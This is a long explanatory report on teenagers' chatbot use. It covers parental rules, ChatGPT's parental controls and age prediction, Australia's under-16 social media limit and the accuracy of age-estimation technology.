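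These findings are mostly correlations, and parents don't set rules at random. *Associations between parental mediation and adolescents' internet addiction* (2022) reports more internet addiction among adolescents whose parents monitored them more, and less among those whose parents discussed the internet with them. Monitoring may backfire, or parents may start monitoring once a child is in trouble and find discussion easier with a child who isn't. In the second case, restriction would look worse than it is and discussion would look better.

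Geurts, Vossen and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Within-Family Effects of Restrictive Mediation Practices and Adolescents' Problematic Social Media Use*, used a better method to find out whether parents' restrictions or problematic use comes first. They surveyed Dutch adolescents up to three times, a year apart, starting with 1,928 of them, and compared each adolescent's answers with his or her own usual level. When symptoms of problematic use rose, such as being unable to think of anything else, adolescents reported a year later that their parents more often told them to stop but set fewer rules. Changes in what parents did had no detectable effect on later symptoms.

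So parents seem to respond to trouble by abandoning agreed rules and just telling the child to switch off. This doesn't prove that rules are useless, since yearly surveys could miss an effect that lasted only weeks, and only 712 adolescents remained by the third survey. Geurts and colleagues also suggest that rules may help more before a habit forms, as strict rules about alcohol did among adolescents who hadn't started drinking.

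Randomised trials avoid the problem of not knowing whether the parents' approach or the child's behaviour came first. In *Effect of Digital Safety Interventions on Parental Practices in Safeguarding Children's Digital Activities*, Zgambo, Anyango and colleagues (2025) pooled five trials of programmes that teach parents about digital safety. Children's screen time fell by about half a standard deviation, though the trials differed widely. Parents can therefore reduce children's screen time, but less screen time is weak evidence that children come to less harm.

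The way parents set a rule may matter as much as the rule. A controlling parent announces that ChatGPT goes off at ten and threatens to take the phone, while a parent who supports the child's autonomy explains why, listens to objections and perhaps lets her choose between ten and half past. *Active Parental Mediation and Adolescent Problematic Internet Use* (2023) cites research in which adolescents had less anxiety and depression when their parents' mediation supported their autonomy than when it was controlling. Cause and effect are unclear here too, since a worried parent of an anxious child may become more controlling. But explaining a rule takes little effort, and it gives a teenager some reason to follow it where her parents can't check.

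### What parents notice and what teenagers describe

Most of this research predates chatbots, but *What Parents Can See* is about AI. It examines 1,489 posts from two teenage forums on Reddit and 139 from six parenting forums, written between January 2023 and July 2026. The posts mentioned companion chatbots or described young people using any AI for company, role-play or support. A language model sorted them by topic, after the researchers checked its classifications against their own.

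| Topic | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or otherwise unsuitable content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

The researchers attribute the gaps to what parents can notice. A child who chats until two in the morning is tired the next day, and a sexual message stands out when a parent reads the log. A conversation about a fight with a friend leaves no such sign, so the 14-year-old's parents could check her phone every week and never realise how much she relied on ChatGPT for advice.

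Parents mostly act on what they can notice. In their posts, 39% described restricting use, 37% supervising it and 32% discussing rules or risks. Only 3% described using the AI with their child, and those children were young. Some parents blocked an app when they discovered it. One parent who read the logs wrote, "I know she's deleting the chats." Another allowed a ten-year-old 15 minutes of ChatGPT a day.

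These figures are shares of posts, not of families. People often write to a parenting forum because something has gone wrong, which probably inflates the figures for sexual content, and many of the parents' posts were about children much younger than the teenagers. With only 139 posts from parents, small differences mean little. But the gap on emotional support is large, and it fits McBain and colleagues' finding that most young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell nobody.

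Conversation is therefore the main way for a parent to learn about this kind of use. *What Parents Can See* cites research in which only about a fifth of parents had talked with their child about appropriate AI use in the previous six months. Teenagers also raised worries that parents didn't, such as chatbots endorsing unrealistic bodies and the lack of confidentiality in using a chatbot as a therapist. A parent may learn more by asking a teenager what she dislikes about chatbots than by asking what she does with them.

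A strict rule could make those conversations rarer. In Australia, parents' awareness of their children's social media use fell after the national age limit took effect, but it is unknown whether a family's ban on chatbots has the same effect.

### What ChatGPT's parental controls do

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and has added to them since. A parent and a teenager each have an account, one invites the other, and the controls start when the other accepts. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes what the parent can then do:

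- block ChatGPT during chosen quiet hours
- start new chats in study mode, which gives hints and step-by-step guidance, either always or at set times
- switch off voice, image generation or ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats
- stop OpenAI from using the teenager's conversations to improve its models, which it does by default
- receive an alert about a serious concern over self-harm or disordered eating, after trained staff have reviewed it, or when OpenAI closes the account over violence

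The parent can't read the conversations, and an alert gives only a brief description of the concern. Either person can end the link between their accounts at any time. If the teenager ends it, OpenAI notifies the parent, but the controls and alerts stop. The arrangement suits a 16-year-old who agrees to it, but does little to stop one who doesn't from leaving.

Other companies give parents different controls. Google lets parents switch Gemini off for a child under 13 through Family Link, its family-account service. Meta announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to block private chats with its AI characters and see the general topics their teenager discussed with its AI. A topic summary could show parents that their teenager relies on AI for emotional support, which parents usually miss. It could also lead a teenager who wants privacy to switch to a chatbot that sends no summaries.

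It is unclear how many families use these controls. *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of Technological Interventions to Prevent Adolescents’ Exposure to Online Pornography* (2024) cites studies in three countries in which very few parents had used web filters, partly because they expected their children to get round them and feared harming their relationship with them. Yet 49% of the British parents in the 2018 study had a filter, at a time when providers were switching filters on by default for new customers. Parents have to set up ChatGPT's controls themselves, so take-up may well be low, particularly among parents who don't know that their child uses it.

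The alerts also performed badly in an independent test. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and the linked parents received no alerts. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that the test produced two alerts in total and that OpenAI disputes the findings.

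Two alerts in 450 prompts doesn't show how often OpenAI would detect real emergencies, since many of the prompts may not have called for an alert. The results for new accounts are more worrying, because a teenager in crisis may also be new to the product. The institute, which takes money from industry and charities, also found that ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made, though it refused explicit sexual role-play. Parents can reasonably treat an alert as urgent, but the absence of an alert doesn't mean that a teenager is safe.

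If a teenager uses an unlinked account, her parents get no alerts and can't set quiet hours, but she may still have some protection. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company automatically applies its teenage settings to users who give an age from 13 to 17, or whom its age-prediction system judges to be under 18. But the institute's testers registered some accounts as adults, and these never switched to the teenage settings, even after the testers wrote that they were 13. So a teenager who secretly opens an account with a false age after her parents ban ChatGPT may have fewer safeguards than if they had allowed it.

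### A rule for a 12-year-old

A 12-year-old is below OpenAI's minimum age but may well have used a chatbot already. Her parents might begin by asking whether she has, and then agree on something like this:

| What the parent says | Reason |
|---|---|
| "You don't have your own account yet." | She is under 13, and a false birth date could give her an adult's settings. |
| "We can use ChatGPT together, on my account, in the kitchen." | The parent learns what she wants to ask, and she watches an adult doubt an answer. |
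| "Try your homework first. Then we can ask for a hint." | In the Turkish experiment, students who practised with an open chatbot learned less. |
| "No companion or role-play apps." | They carry the greatest risk of attachment and sexual content, and she doesn't need them for school. |
| "Phones charge downstairs at night." | Parents are least able to help with what happens at two in the morning. |
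| "If you use one somewhere else, or it upsets you, tell me. You won't be in trouble." | Children often keep bad experiences with chatbots to themselves. |
| "We'll change this when you turn 13." | She has a date to wait for, and less reason to go behind her parents' backs. |

This rule bans private use but allows supervised use, and the Dutch findings give some reason to be firm this early, before she has formed a habit. The supervised use in the kitchen is the doubtful part, because using ChatGPT with a parent might give a child a taste for it, as drinking with a parent may do for alcohol. Parents who know they won't have time to supervise would do better to say no for now than to promise supervision and then leave their child alone with the laptop.

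A child who finds mistakes in ChatGPT's answers and talks freely about what she asked may be ready at 13 for an account linked to a parent's. If her parents find a secret account, they need to know what she used it for before they make the rules stricter. If she wanted help with fractions, she needs more time with them at the kitchen table, but if she was lonely, she needs company, which deleting the app won't provide.

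### A rule for a 16-year-old

At 16 she can get a chatbot almost anywhere, so the rule depends on her consent. She could write the first draft herself. The final version might be:

1. She uses an account that gives her real age and is linked to a parent's. This gets her the teenage safeguards and gives her parents a chance, though a poor one, of hearing about a crisis.
2. Her parents don't read her chats unless they believe she is in danger. Routine checks would teach her to delete things, and would probably miss the conversations that matter most.
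3. ChatGPT is off from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. on school nights. Because she may feel worst at those hours, she can wake a parent at any time, and she has the number of a crisis line.
4. Study mode is on while she does homework. The institute found it easy to skip, so she has to accept that she will sit the exam without it.
5. The limits on sensitive content stay on, and OpenAI may not use her chats to improve its models.
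6. She doesn't use companion chatbots built for romance.
7. If she is thinking about suicide, has stopped eating properly or is afraid of someone, she tells a person as well as any chatbot she has told.
8. She can report a bad conversation without punishment, and the family reviews the rule every three months.

The teenager will probably object most to the sixth clause. One parent in the Reddit study thought sexual messages to an AI were less worrying than sexual messages to people, and a ban could lead the teenager to message people instead. Parents who can't enforce the clause may prefer to ask her to tell them if she starts using an app it bans, and to stop if the app begins to replace time with her friends. The seventh clause says "as well as" because a teenager may find it easier to tell her mother something she has already put into words for ChatGPT.

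If a teenager unlinks her account from her parents' account, they should ask why before they react. She may have wanted to use ChatGPT at midnight before an exam, which is a reason to change the permitted hours. If she keeps to the rule for a few months and can say where the chatbot has been wrong, her parents can let her decide when to use it.

A teenager's chatbot use calls for a tighter rule if she loses sleep over it, stops seeing friends, panics when the service is down, or believes what the chatbot tells her about her own worth. *What Parents Can See* cites research in which parents treated a single flirtatious message or mention of suicide as high risk, while experts looked for patterns over time. The experts' approach makes sense for flirting, but a parent should ask her directly about suicide the first time it comes up, even if the mention turns out to be from a school essay.

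### When a child needs a firmer limit

Some 16-year-olds need a stricter rule than the one for their age. One bad reply could do much more harm to a teenager who has recently harmed herself, has an eating disorder, is losing touch with reality or can't stop using a companion chatbot, and the tests give no reason to rely on ChatGPT's safeguards. A parent could reasonably stop all her private use for a few weeks, remove companion apps and keep devices out of her bedroom at night, preferably under a plan agreed with a doctor or therapist. She can still use AI for schoolwork with an adult beside her.

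The danger is taking the chatbot away with nothing in its place. During an outage, one teenager in the Reddit study asked how to hold back thoughts of suicide without it. Before parents take it away from a teenager who relies on it this way, they should arrange who will be with her that evening, whom she can call at night and when she will see a professional. They should also tell her that they are setting the limit because she is unwell, not to punish her for confiding in a machine. If she may be in immediate danger, they should stay with her, call the emergency services or a crisis line, and deal with ChatGPT later.

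## National minimum ages and Australia's social media limit

Unlike a family's rule, a national minimum age covers every child in the country and leaves companies to enforce it. Australia was the first country to try this for social media, with a minimum age of 16 that took effect on 10 December 2025. The limit doesn't apply to ChatGPT, but it is the closest large test of what a national age limit for AI assistants might do.

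### What the law requires

Australian law requires social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, listed ten platforms that it thought the law covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. When the law began, a company that didn't comply risked a fine of up to A$49.5 million. Neither children who keep an account nor their parents face a penalty, according to the regulator's first evaluation of the law, *Early days, early insights* (2026).

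Each company chooses how to establish its users' ages, although the regulator warned that a typed birth date alone would not be enough. The law restricts accounts rather than viewing, so a 12-year-old may still watch YouTube without logging in. None of the ten platforms is mainly a chatbot, but Snapchat includes one called My AI, and a child who loses her Snapchat account also loses access to it.

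If the 14-year-old lived in Australia, Instagram would have to try to find and close her account, but she could keep using ChatGPT. If Instagram never found her account, the law would not punish her or her parents.

### What changed in three months

The regulator surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, and one parent of each, shortly before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026. Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the study.

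| | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Children who played online games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Parents unaware of their child's social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |
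| Children who thought most people their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |

The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth, but the share using the platforms fell much less. About seven in ten of the children who had started with an account still had one. Of all the children, 13% had gone from having an account to having none, but most of them kept using the platforms without one. Only 3% of all the children, or roughly 6% of those who had started with an account, had both given up their accounts and stopped using the restricted platforms, and some of them might have stopped anyway.

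Using a platform without an account may still be an improvement, because a child who isn't logged in generally can't post or receive private messages. One child complained, "Now I can only view as a guest, which is limited." But the three-month survey didn't measure most online harms, so nobody knows whether children who browse as guests are harmed less.

The regulator asked the 357 children who still had an account how they had kept it, and let them give more than one reason. Half (50.2%) said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37.1% had an account that listed them as 16 or older. For 18.2%, a platform had checked their age and got it wrong. Parents had helped 10.9% get around the limit, 8.5% had opened a new account after losing one, and 7.4% had used a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

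Some children may have entered their false ages before the law existed, since most social media platforms already had a minimum age of 13. A girl who claimed to be 13 when she was nine would have an account that listed her age as 16 by the time she was 12. The 50.2% figure leaves out children whose accounts a platform had found and closed, so the share of all children who escaped a check is probably lower.

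Before the law, 43.8% of children expected it to affect them badly. Three months later, 19.9% said it had, 11.5% reported a good effect, and 65.4% reported no effect. Sleep, self-esteem, distress and wellbeing hadn't measurably changed. Across the sample as a whole, arguments between parents and children about digital technology hadn't either. Social media use had changed so little that a large improvement in mental health would have been hard to attribute to the law anyway.

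### What parents knew and what children believed

The rise in parents who didn't know their child used social media is the most worrying result, because a parent can't help with a problem on an app they think their child has left. Among children who used social media, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 35.4% to 49.1% for those aged 10 to 12, and from 20.2% to 33.2% for girls. The increases for boys and for children aged 13 to 15 were smaller and could be due to chance.

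Children may have started to hide their use. One parent wrote that the limit had "taught them to be sneaky". Parents may also have assumed that the law had worked and stopped asking. Another explanation, from the eSafety Commissioner, is that publicity before the law took effect had made parents unusually attentive when they answered the first survey.

The same survey provides a rough check on whether the law caused the drop in parents' awareness of their children's social media use. It also asked about online games, which the law doesn't restrict, and the share of parents who definitely knew that their child played fell from 80.7% to 69.1%. Parents' awareness of messaging hardly changed. So something other than the law, such as the time of year or new players whose parents didn't yet know they played, may account for part of the drop for social media.

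Parents knew even less about their children's AI use, although no ban gave children a reason to hide it. Before the social media limit began, 39.3% of the parents whose children had recently used an AI chatbot didn't know it. Three months later the figure was 31.9%, a fall that could be due to chance. A minimum age for AI assistants might reduce parents' awareness further, but many are already unaware that their children use them.

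Children's beliefs about their peers changed more than their peers' behaviour did. The share who thought most people their age used social media fell by 11 percentage points, while actual use of the restricted platforms fell by about four. Fewer children thought those without social media were missing out (36.3%, down from 43.3%), and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed (17.3%, down from 22.6%). These changes somewhat support the argument that a rule for everyone can relieve peer pressure, although months of news coverage could also have caused them.

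The relief may not last if children find that their friends stayed on social media. One parent described a 14-year-old who left Snapchat when the law changed and enjoyed being disconnected, but went back after being left out by friends who were still on it. Another child, who missed posting on Instagram, wrote, "It's unfair just because I follow the rules I miss out." Parents were as worried as before that their child would be left out if they didn't do what other parents did.

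### Did children move to chatbots?

Some online activity seems to have shifted. Children used messaging services and online games more often than before the law, and girls accounted for most of the clear increase in messaging. The share using Pinterest, which isn't on the regulator's list, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. The share using Reddit rose from 6.1% to 9.4%, but Reddit is restricted, so those children hadn't moved to a platform considered safer under the law.

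Children did not report using AI chatbots significantly more often in the second survey. Of the 803 children, 442 had used one in the four weeks before the first survey and 462 in the four weeks before the second. This is weak evidence against a move from social media to chatbots, because the survey combined assistants with companion chatbots. If a child stopped asking ChatGPT about homework and began talking to a companion every night, the survey might show no change.

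In another Australian study, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) surveyed teenagers aged 12 to 16 before the law and three months after it, and asked about AI companions separately. In every age group, more said they now spent less time with companions (23% to 40%) than said they spent more (8% to 12%). This included those aged 16 and over, whom the law doesn't restrict, so the law probably wasn't the main cause.

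Displacement is hard to judge while most children keep their access, because they have no reason to look for a substitute. If a quarter of the 13% who had lost or given up every account began using a companion chatbot, use across all the children would rise by only about three percentage points, which a survey of this size could easily miss. If companies then enforced the limit fully and a quarter of all the original account holders did the same, the rise would be about 13 points, which researchers could hardly have predicted from the earlier result.

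### Two smaller studies

Barnes and colleagues tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over, a method economists had used to study the drinking age. They obtained follow-up answers from 408 teenagers, but few were close enough to their 16th birthday to be useful. The main comparison of daily social media use included 49 teenagers below the limit and 38 above it. The estimated difference was 5 percentage points, with a margin of error running from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. That is compatible with almost any effect, including a large one, and the researchers say the study was too small.

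At 16, Australian teenagers can also get a learner's driving licence and, in most states, consent to sex. Even a larger study would have to separate the effect of the social media law from the effects of these other changes.

The simpler before-and-after figures are more interesting, though they are less rigorous:

| Age at follow-up | Used social media daily, before | Used social media daily, three months after |
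|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | 51% | 49% |
| 14–15 | 78% | 69% |
| 16 and over | 80% | 89% |

If the 14- and 15-year-olds would otherwise have followed the same path as the older group, the law cut their daily use by about 18 points. That would be a substantial success, about twice the drop found by comparing the younger teenagers only with their earlier selves. But the older group had only about 100 members, and their rise might be partly due to chance or the greater freedom that comes with age, so the younger teenagers might not have followed it. Two-thirds of the sample lived in New South Wales, and the researchers recruited partly through social media advertisements, which probably attracted families that used social media more.

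The latest figures come from July 2026, seven months after the limit began. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a survey in *JAMA Pediatrics* of 136 Australians aged 14 and 15. Of these, 57 had lost an account and 60 had been asked to verify their age, but 105 had kept or created at least one account, so at least 26 had lost one account and kept or created another. The respondents' daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. More than two years separate the surveys, so if use would otherwise have grown in that time, the comparison would hide a real reduction.

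### Did the ban fail, or did companies hardly apply it?

Opponents can read these results as proof that a ban doesn't work, while supporters can say that companies have barely tried it. The two readings predict different things:

| | If a ban doesn't work even when applied | If companies hardly applied it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Most children face a serious check | Many children never face one | Half of those who kept accounts cited a platform that hadn't asked their age |
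| Ways around the limit | Common | Rare, because children don't need them | VPNs were rare, but false ages were common |
| Children who lose their accounts | Most return to the platforms | Most stay away | Most continued without an account |
| Use after stricter enforcement | Falls little | Falls substantially | Unknown |

The first two rows mostly support the view that companies hardly applied the law. Barnes and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the under-16s who still used restricted platforms had met an age check, but the most common kind was just a question about their age. Only 13% of those aged 12 to 13 and 27% of those aged 14 to 15 had been asked for a selfie or another picture. Low VPN use is weak evidence of how hard children would try to get around a serious check, since few had faced one.

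The third row is a problem for supporters. The eSafety Commissioner attributes the small effects to platforms that hadn't yet checked ages properly, but about three in four children who no longer had any account still used a restricted platform. Better account checks wouldn't change that, because the law lets children view the platforms without an account. Closing accounts may not be enough to keep children away from social media, even when companies do it well, though it could still do a good deal to spare them private messages from strangers and a personalised feed.

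Supporters can point to Britain, where visits to pornographic websites fell by 30% to 50% after age checks began, according to research that Barnes and colleagues cite. This suggests checks can change behaviour when websites carry them out. But VPN subscriptions also surged, in some cases by more than 1,000%, so part of the fall may be British visitors who appeared to be in another country. Teenagers also need their friends on Snapchat but not on a pornographic website, so their reasons for getting around the checks are different.

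Blaming weak enforcement doesn't fully defend the law either, because a legislature that chooses a ban also chooses to depend on companies that lose users by complying. An underage account stays open unless the company detects it, so an age limit that covers existing accounts may need more enforcement than a drinking age before it does any good.

Evidence from the first months suggests that the law, as companies applied it, did little to reduce overall use among children under 16. It is not yet clear whether a well-enforced version would work. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the limit might do more for children who haven't started using social media than for teenagers who already have the habit, a possibility that a survey of current 14-year-olds can't test.

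### Why the law's effect is so hard to measure

The regulator's study has no control group, because the law applied to every Australian under 16 on the same day. It can show what changed, but not what would have happened without the law. The first survey ran from near the end of the Australian school year into the summer holidays, and the second took place during term. In the second survey, children reported doing more homework, which surely had more to do with being in school than with the law. Being back among classmates could also have increased messaging.

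The regulator also surveyed 218 teenagers who were 16 or 17 by the second survey, and whom the limit didn't cover, but it left them out of its analysis. They differ from younger children, so the comparison would be imperfect, but both groups went through the same change of season and saw the same news. If the older teenagers' messaging rose just as much, the law probably didn't cause the rise among younger children.

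Three months is also very short. A habit may take longer to break, and the regulator didn't expect much change in mental health so soon. It scheduled another survey for June and July 2026 but has apparently not yet published the results. It plans further surveys after 12 and 24 months. Barnes and colleagues also planned a 12-month follow-up for December 2026.

Later surveys will have a different weakness, because people drop out. According to the Social Research Centre's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026), the technical report on the regulator's survey, 475 of the 1,021 families in the second round came from a panel the company had recruited at random. The other 546 came from a panel that people choose to join. The company expected to keep 78% of the randomly recruited panel after two years but only 8% of the opt-in panel. If families struggling with social media are more or less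 likely than others to drop out, the two-year results could mislead even though the first sample was broadly representative.

The number of accounts removed is a better measure of companies' activity than of how many children are off social media, because one child can have several accounts and open another after losing one. The Australian government said that companies had removed more than five million accounts, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). The Irish Times' *One year on from Australia’s social media ban* (2026) reports that Meta alone had removed more than 1.5 million.

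### Stricter enforcement

The Australian government responded in June 2026 by announcing that it would double the maximum fine for companies to A$99 million and let the regulator demand evidence of what they had done, including from firms that supply age checks. By October the maximum had reached A$109.2 million, according to InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026). The higher figure probably reflects a rise in the value of the "penalty units" that Australian law uses to set such fines.

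Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Social media ban* that the government is also preparing to take Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube to court. The law itself is being challenged in Australia's highest court, in a hearing that began in November (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

If the law survives, stricter enforcement would test it better than the first three months did. If Instagram tightened its age checks six months before TikTok, for example, researchers could see whether Instagram's young users stop, move to TikTok or find a way back, using TikTok's users as a comparison. They would need data from before the checks changed, and would need to ask about companion chatbots separately from homework help.

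### Britain's plans for chatbots

Britain intends to adopt a social media limit like Australia's and add rules for AI. According to MLex, a news service that covers regulation, Britain plans mandatory breaks for chatbot users under 18 and a minimum age of 18 for romantic companion chatbots. The breaks imply that teenagers would still have access to AI assistants. These are announced plans, so there are no results yet.

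For the 14-year-old, the British approach would set a different rule for each kind of product. She would lose Instagram and be barred from a chatbot that plays a boyfriend, but she could keep asking ChatGPT about algebra if she took the required breaks. The breaks would do little to protect her from a bad reply to a personal question, because ChatGPT can give one in the first minute.

Once Britain enforces its limits, children may turn to VPNs more than ministers expected when they decided not to restrict VPN use. Subscriptions surged after the pornography age checks began, which suggests this could happen, though the surge doesn't show how many of the new customers were children.

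Other countries may adopt limits before Australia's later results arrive. Barnes and colleagues report that the French National Assembly has voted to bar under-15s from having social media accounts, and that Denmark, Spain and several other countries are considering similar laws. If each law takes effect nationwide on a single date, with no comparison group, its effects will be as hard to measure as the effects of Australia's limit.

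### When the product helps with homework and has no friends on it

An age limit of 16 for AI assistants would probably have different effects from Australia's social media limit, even if companies enforced it equally well. The most encouraging Australian finding was that children felt less left out without social media. A chatbot limit could offer much less of that relief, because most chatbot use is private. If pupils feel pressure to use chatbots for graded essays, schools can address it with supervised tests, without a national ban.

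Teenagers can switch chatbots even if their friends don't, so a limit could look successful in ChatGPT's figures while teenagers' total use of chatbots barely fell. A legislature would need to measure use of all chatbots, including those built into search engines and other apps, before claiming that a minimum age had worked.

About one in nine Australian children who kept a social media account said that their parents had helped them get around the limit, even though most parents supported the law. More parents might help a child keep an AI assistant that explains her algebra, particularly if they can't explain it themselves or pay for a tutor. A law could make this less likely by exempting products that schools supply, but it would have to define them. A definition that included any general-purpose assistant a teacher had approved would let children use the same assistant for personal advice,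 while one limited to maths tutors would leave them without help with everything else.

Copying Australia's focus on accounts could leave children less protected when they use chatbots. Social media users who are logged out can't post or send private messages, and they lose much of the personalised feed. But a chatbot that answers people without an account can still give a child nearly everything she wants from it, and can still give her a bad reply about self-harm. Without an account, she would also lose the linked parental controls and any record that she is a teenager. A limit on AI assistants would therefore have to cover use without an account as well, so anyone, including an adult, might have to prove their age before asking a chatbot a question.

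## Age checks and their errors

A rule that treats teenagers differently from adults works only if the company can tell which users are teenagers. Companies have five main ways of finding out. In general, the ones that require the least from the user are the easiest to fool.

### What each method asks for

Asking users to type in a birth date collects the least personal information of any age check. The company calculates an age from the date but doesn't verify it. An honest user discloses only a birthday, and a child can claim to be 18 by entering a false one.

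Facial age estimation needs a live selfie. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025), a report on a trial funded by the Australian government, describes how the software captures the image, analyses features such as skin texture and bone structure, passes on an estimate or just "over 18: yes", and then deletes the image. This typically took 40 seconds or less. The software doesn't need to identify the user, who can stay anonymous if the company does delete the image.

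Age can also be predicted from behaviour, using a model that searches data the company already holds, such as when an account is active, for patterns typical of teenagers. This can identify a child who entered a false birth date years ago. But the company has to analyse every user's habits, including those of adults who never agreed to an age check.

In an identity document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and the checker reads the date of birth. A careful checker also compares the photo on the document with a live selfie to confirm that the document belongs to the user. This is probably the most accurate method for people who have a document, but it also reveals the most personal information, usually including a full name.

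In the last method, a parent enters a child's age when setting up a device or an app-store account, and apps that request it then receive an age range, such as 13 to 15. The app receives no face image or identity document, and the family gives the age once instead of at every service. Ambrose's optional child setting would work similarly. The age range can be wrong if the parent enters an incorrect age or the child uses an adult's tablet.

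### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

OpenAI starts with the birth date a user gives and then predicts her age from her behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may consider the general topics she talks about, the times of day she uses ChatGPT, how she uses the account and how long it has existed. The prediction can override the birth date and can change over time.

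Suppose that the 14-year-old registered as an adult, and the system notices that she asks about school algebra every afternoon. If it works as intended:

1. ChatGPT moves her account into ChatGPT for Teens, the version with extra safeguards.
2. She gets an email and a prompt inviting her to verify her age.
3. She can ignore both and carry on using the teen version, with her account still active.

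The teen version handles some subjects with extra care and may reduce graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role-play, and material that promotes extreme dieting or body shaming. It also shows no advertisements. Users can still ask about algebra or a friend who has stopped speaking to them.

If a new prediction moves an adult into the teen version, they can appeal at any time through the account settings. The appeal goes to Persona, an outside identity-checking company, which asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms that the user is 18 or older, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting that user's age. This option isn't always available to other adults. In January 2026, OpenAI promised that anyone wrongly placed in the under-18 version would "always have a fast, simple way" to correct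 it.

OpenAI admits that the system is "not perfect" but gives no error rate on its help page. In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The rate may have changed since then. It is also hard to judge without knowing the share of adults classed as minors, because a system could catch every minor by classing everyone as a minor. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults ended up in the teen version during the global rollout, but not how often this happened.

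None of the Youth AI Safety Institute's test accounts, which registered as adults, switched, a worse result than the 12% figure would suggest. This result isn't an error rate either, because the accounts belonged to testers working through prompts, whose habits may not have resembled a teenager's. The system's failure to catch a direct statement of age is harder to excuse, especially since the testers found that the chatbot itself acknowledged being told they were 13.

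### How often software misjudges a face

There are better figures for faces. The Australian trial ran about 28,000 facial image tests, mostly on school pupils, and compared the results with each person's true age. These are the average errors for a minimum age of 13 and for one of 16:

| True age | Minimum age of 13 | Minimum age of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 63% wrongly accepted | 25% wrongly accepted (all under-13s) |
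| 13 | 24% wrongly refused | 38% wrongly accepted |
| 14 | 10% wrongly refused | 59% wrongly accepted |
| 15 | 6% wrongly refused | 73% wrongly accepted |
| 16 | 1% wrongly refused | 14% wrongly refused |
| 17 | 1% wrongly refused | 9% wrongly refused |
| 18 | Under 1% wrongly refused | 2% wrongly refused |

If Australia had relied on one of these software age estimates alone, a 14-year-old would have had about a six in ten chance of passing as 16. Nearly three-quarters of the 15-year-olds passed, but fewer than half should have if the software were equally likely to guess too high or too low. This suggests that it tended to overestimate the ages of younger teenagers.

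The results are averages over six or seven providers. The best products' estimates were wrong by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average, compared with roughly two and a half years for all the products together. However, the figures for a minimum age of 16 leave out two providers that consistently did badly. The Age Check Certification Scheme report is inconsistent. Its text gives the share of 16-year-olds wrongly refused by a limit of 16 as 8.5%, but its table gives 13.9%. It also describes 11- and 12-year-olds as "reliably rejected" by a limit of 13, although a separate table shows 47% of the 11-year-olds getting through.

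The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a larger and harsher comparison. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested six algorithms on about 11 million official photographs, including visa pictures and police mugshots. On one set of visa photographs, the best algorithm had an average error of 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in 2014.

Hanaoka and colleagues warn that average error is the wrong measure for an age limit. It doesn't show how many people the software judges to be much older than they are, and this is the error that lets children in. NIST therefore also uses a test called Challenge 25, named after the practice of asking anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age. An algorithm fails when it estimates that someone aged 14 to 17 is over 25. In the first round, the best algorithm failed in 4.7% of cases and the worst in 35.3%,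 according to Biometric Update, a trade news site. *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, also from Biometric Update, reports that the lowest rate was 1.7% by May 2026.

The NIST result is much better than the Australian figures, mainly because the software has an easier task. A 17-year-old has to look about eight years older to get through, whereas a 15-year-old has to look only one year older to pass as 16. The wider margin also means that most adults under 25 have to prove their age in another way. NIST used stored photographs, so its results don't cover people who use make-up or a disguise to look older.

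### Why errors gather near the cut-off

Suppose an age-estimation method is right on average and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. For a 12-year-old to pass as 18, the method would have to overestimate their age by at least six years, which would happen less than 1% of the time. A 15-year-old would need an overestimate of three years and would pass about 12% of the time. Someone aged 17 and a half would need only six months and would pass 42% of the time. An adult of 30 would almost never be refused, but someone who turned 18 yesterday would be refused about half the time.

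Estimating age from behaviour has the same problem, perhaps more severely. A student's questions don't change on her 18th birthday, and she may be in the same class as people who are still 17.

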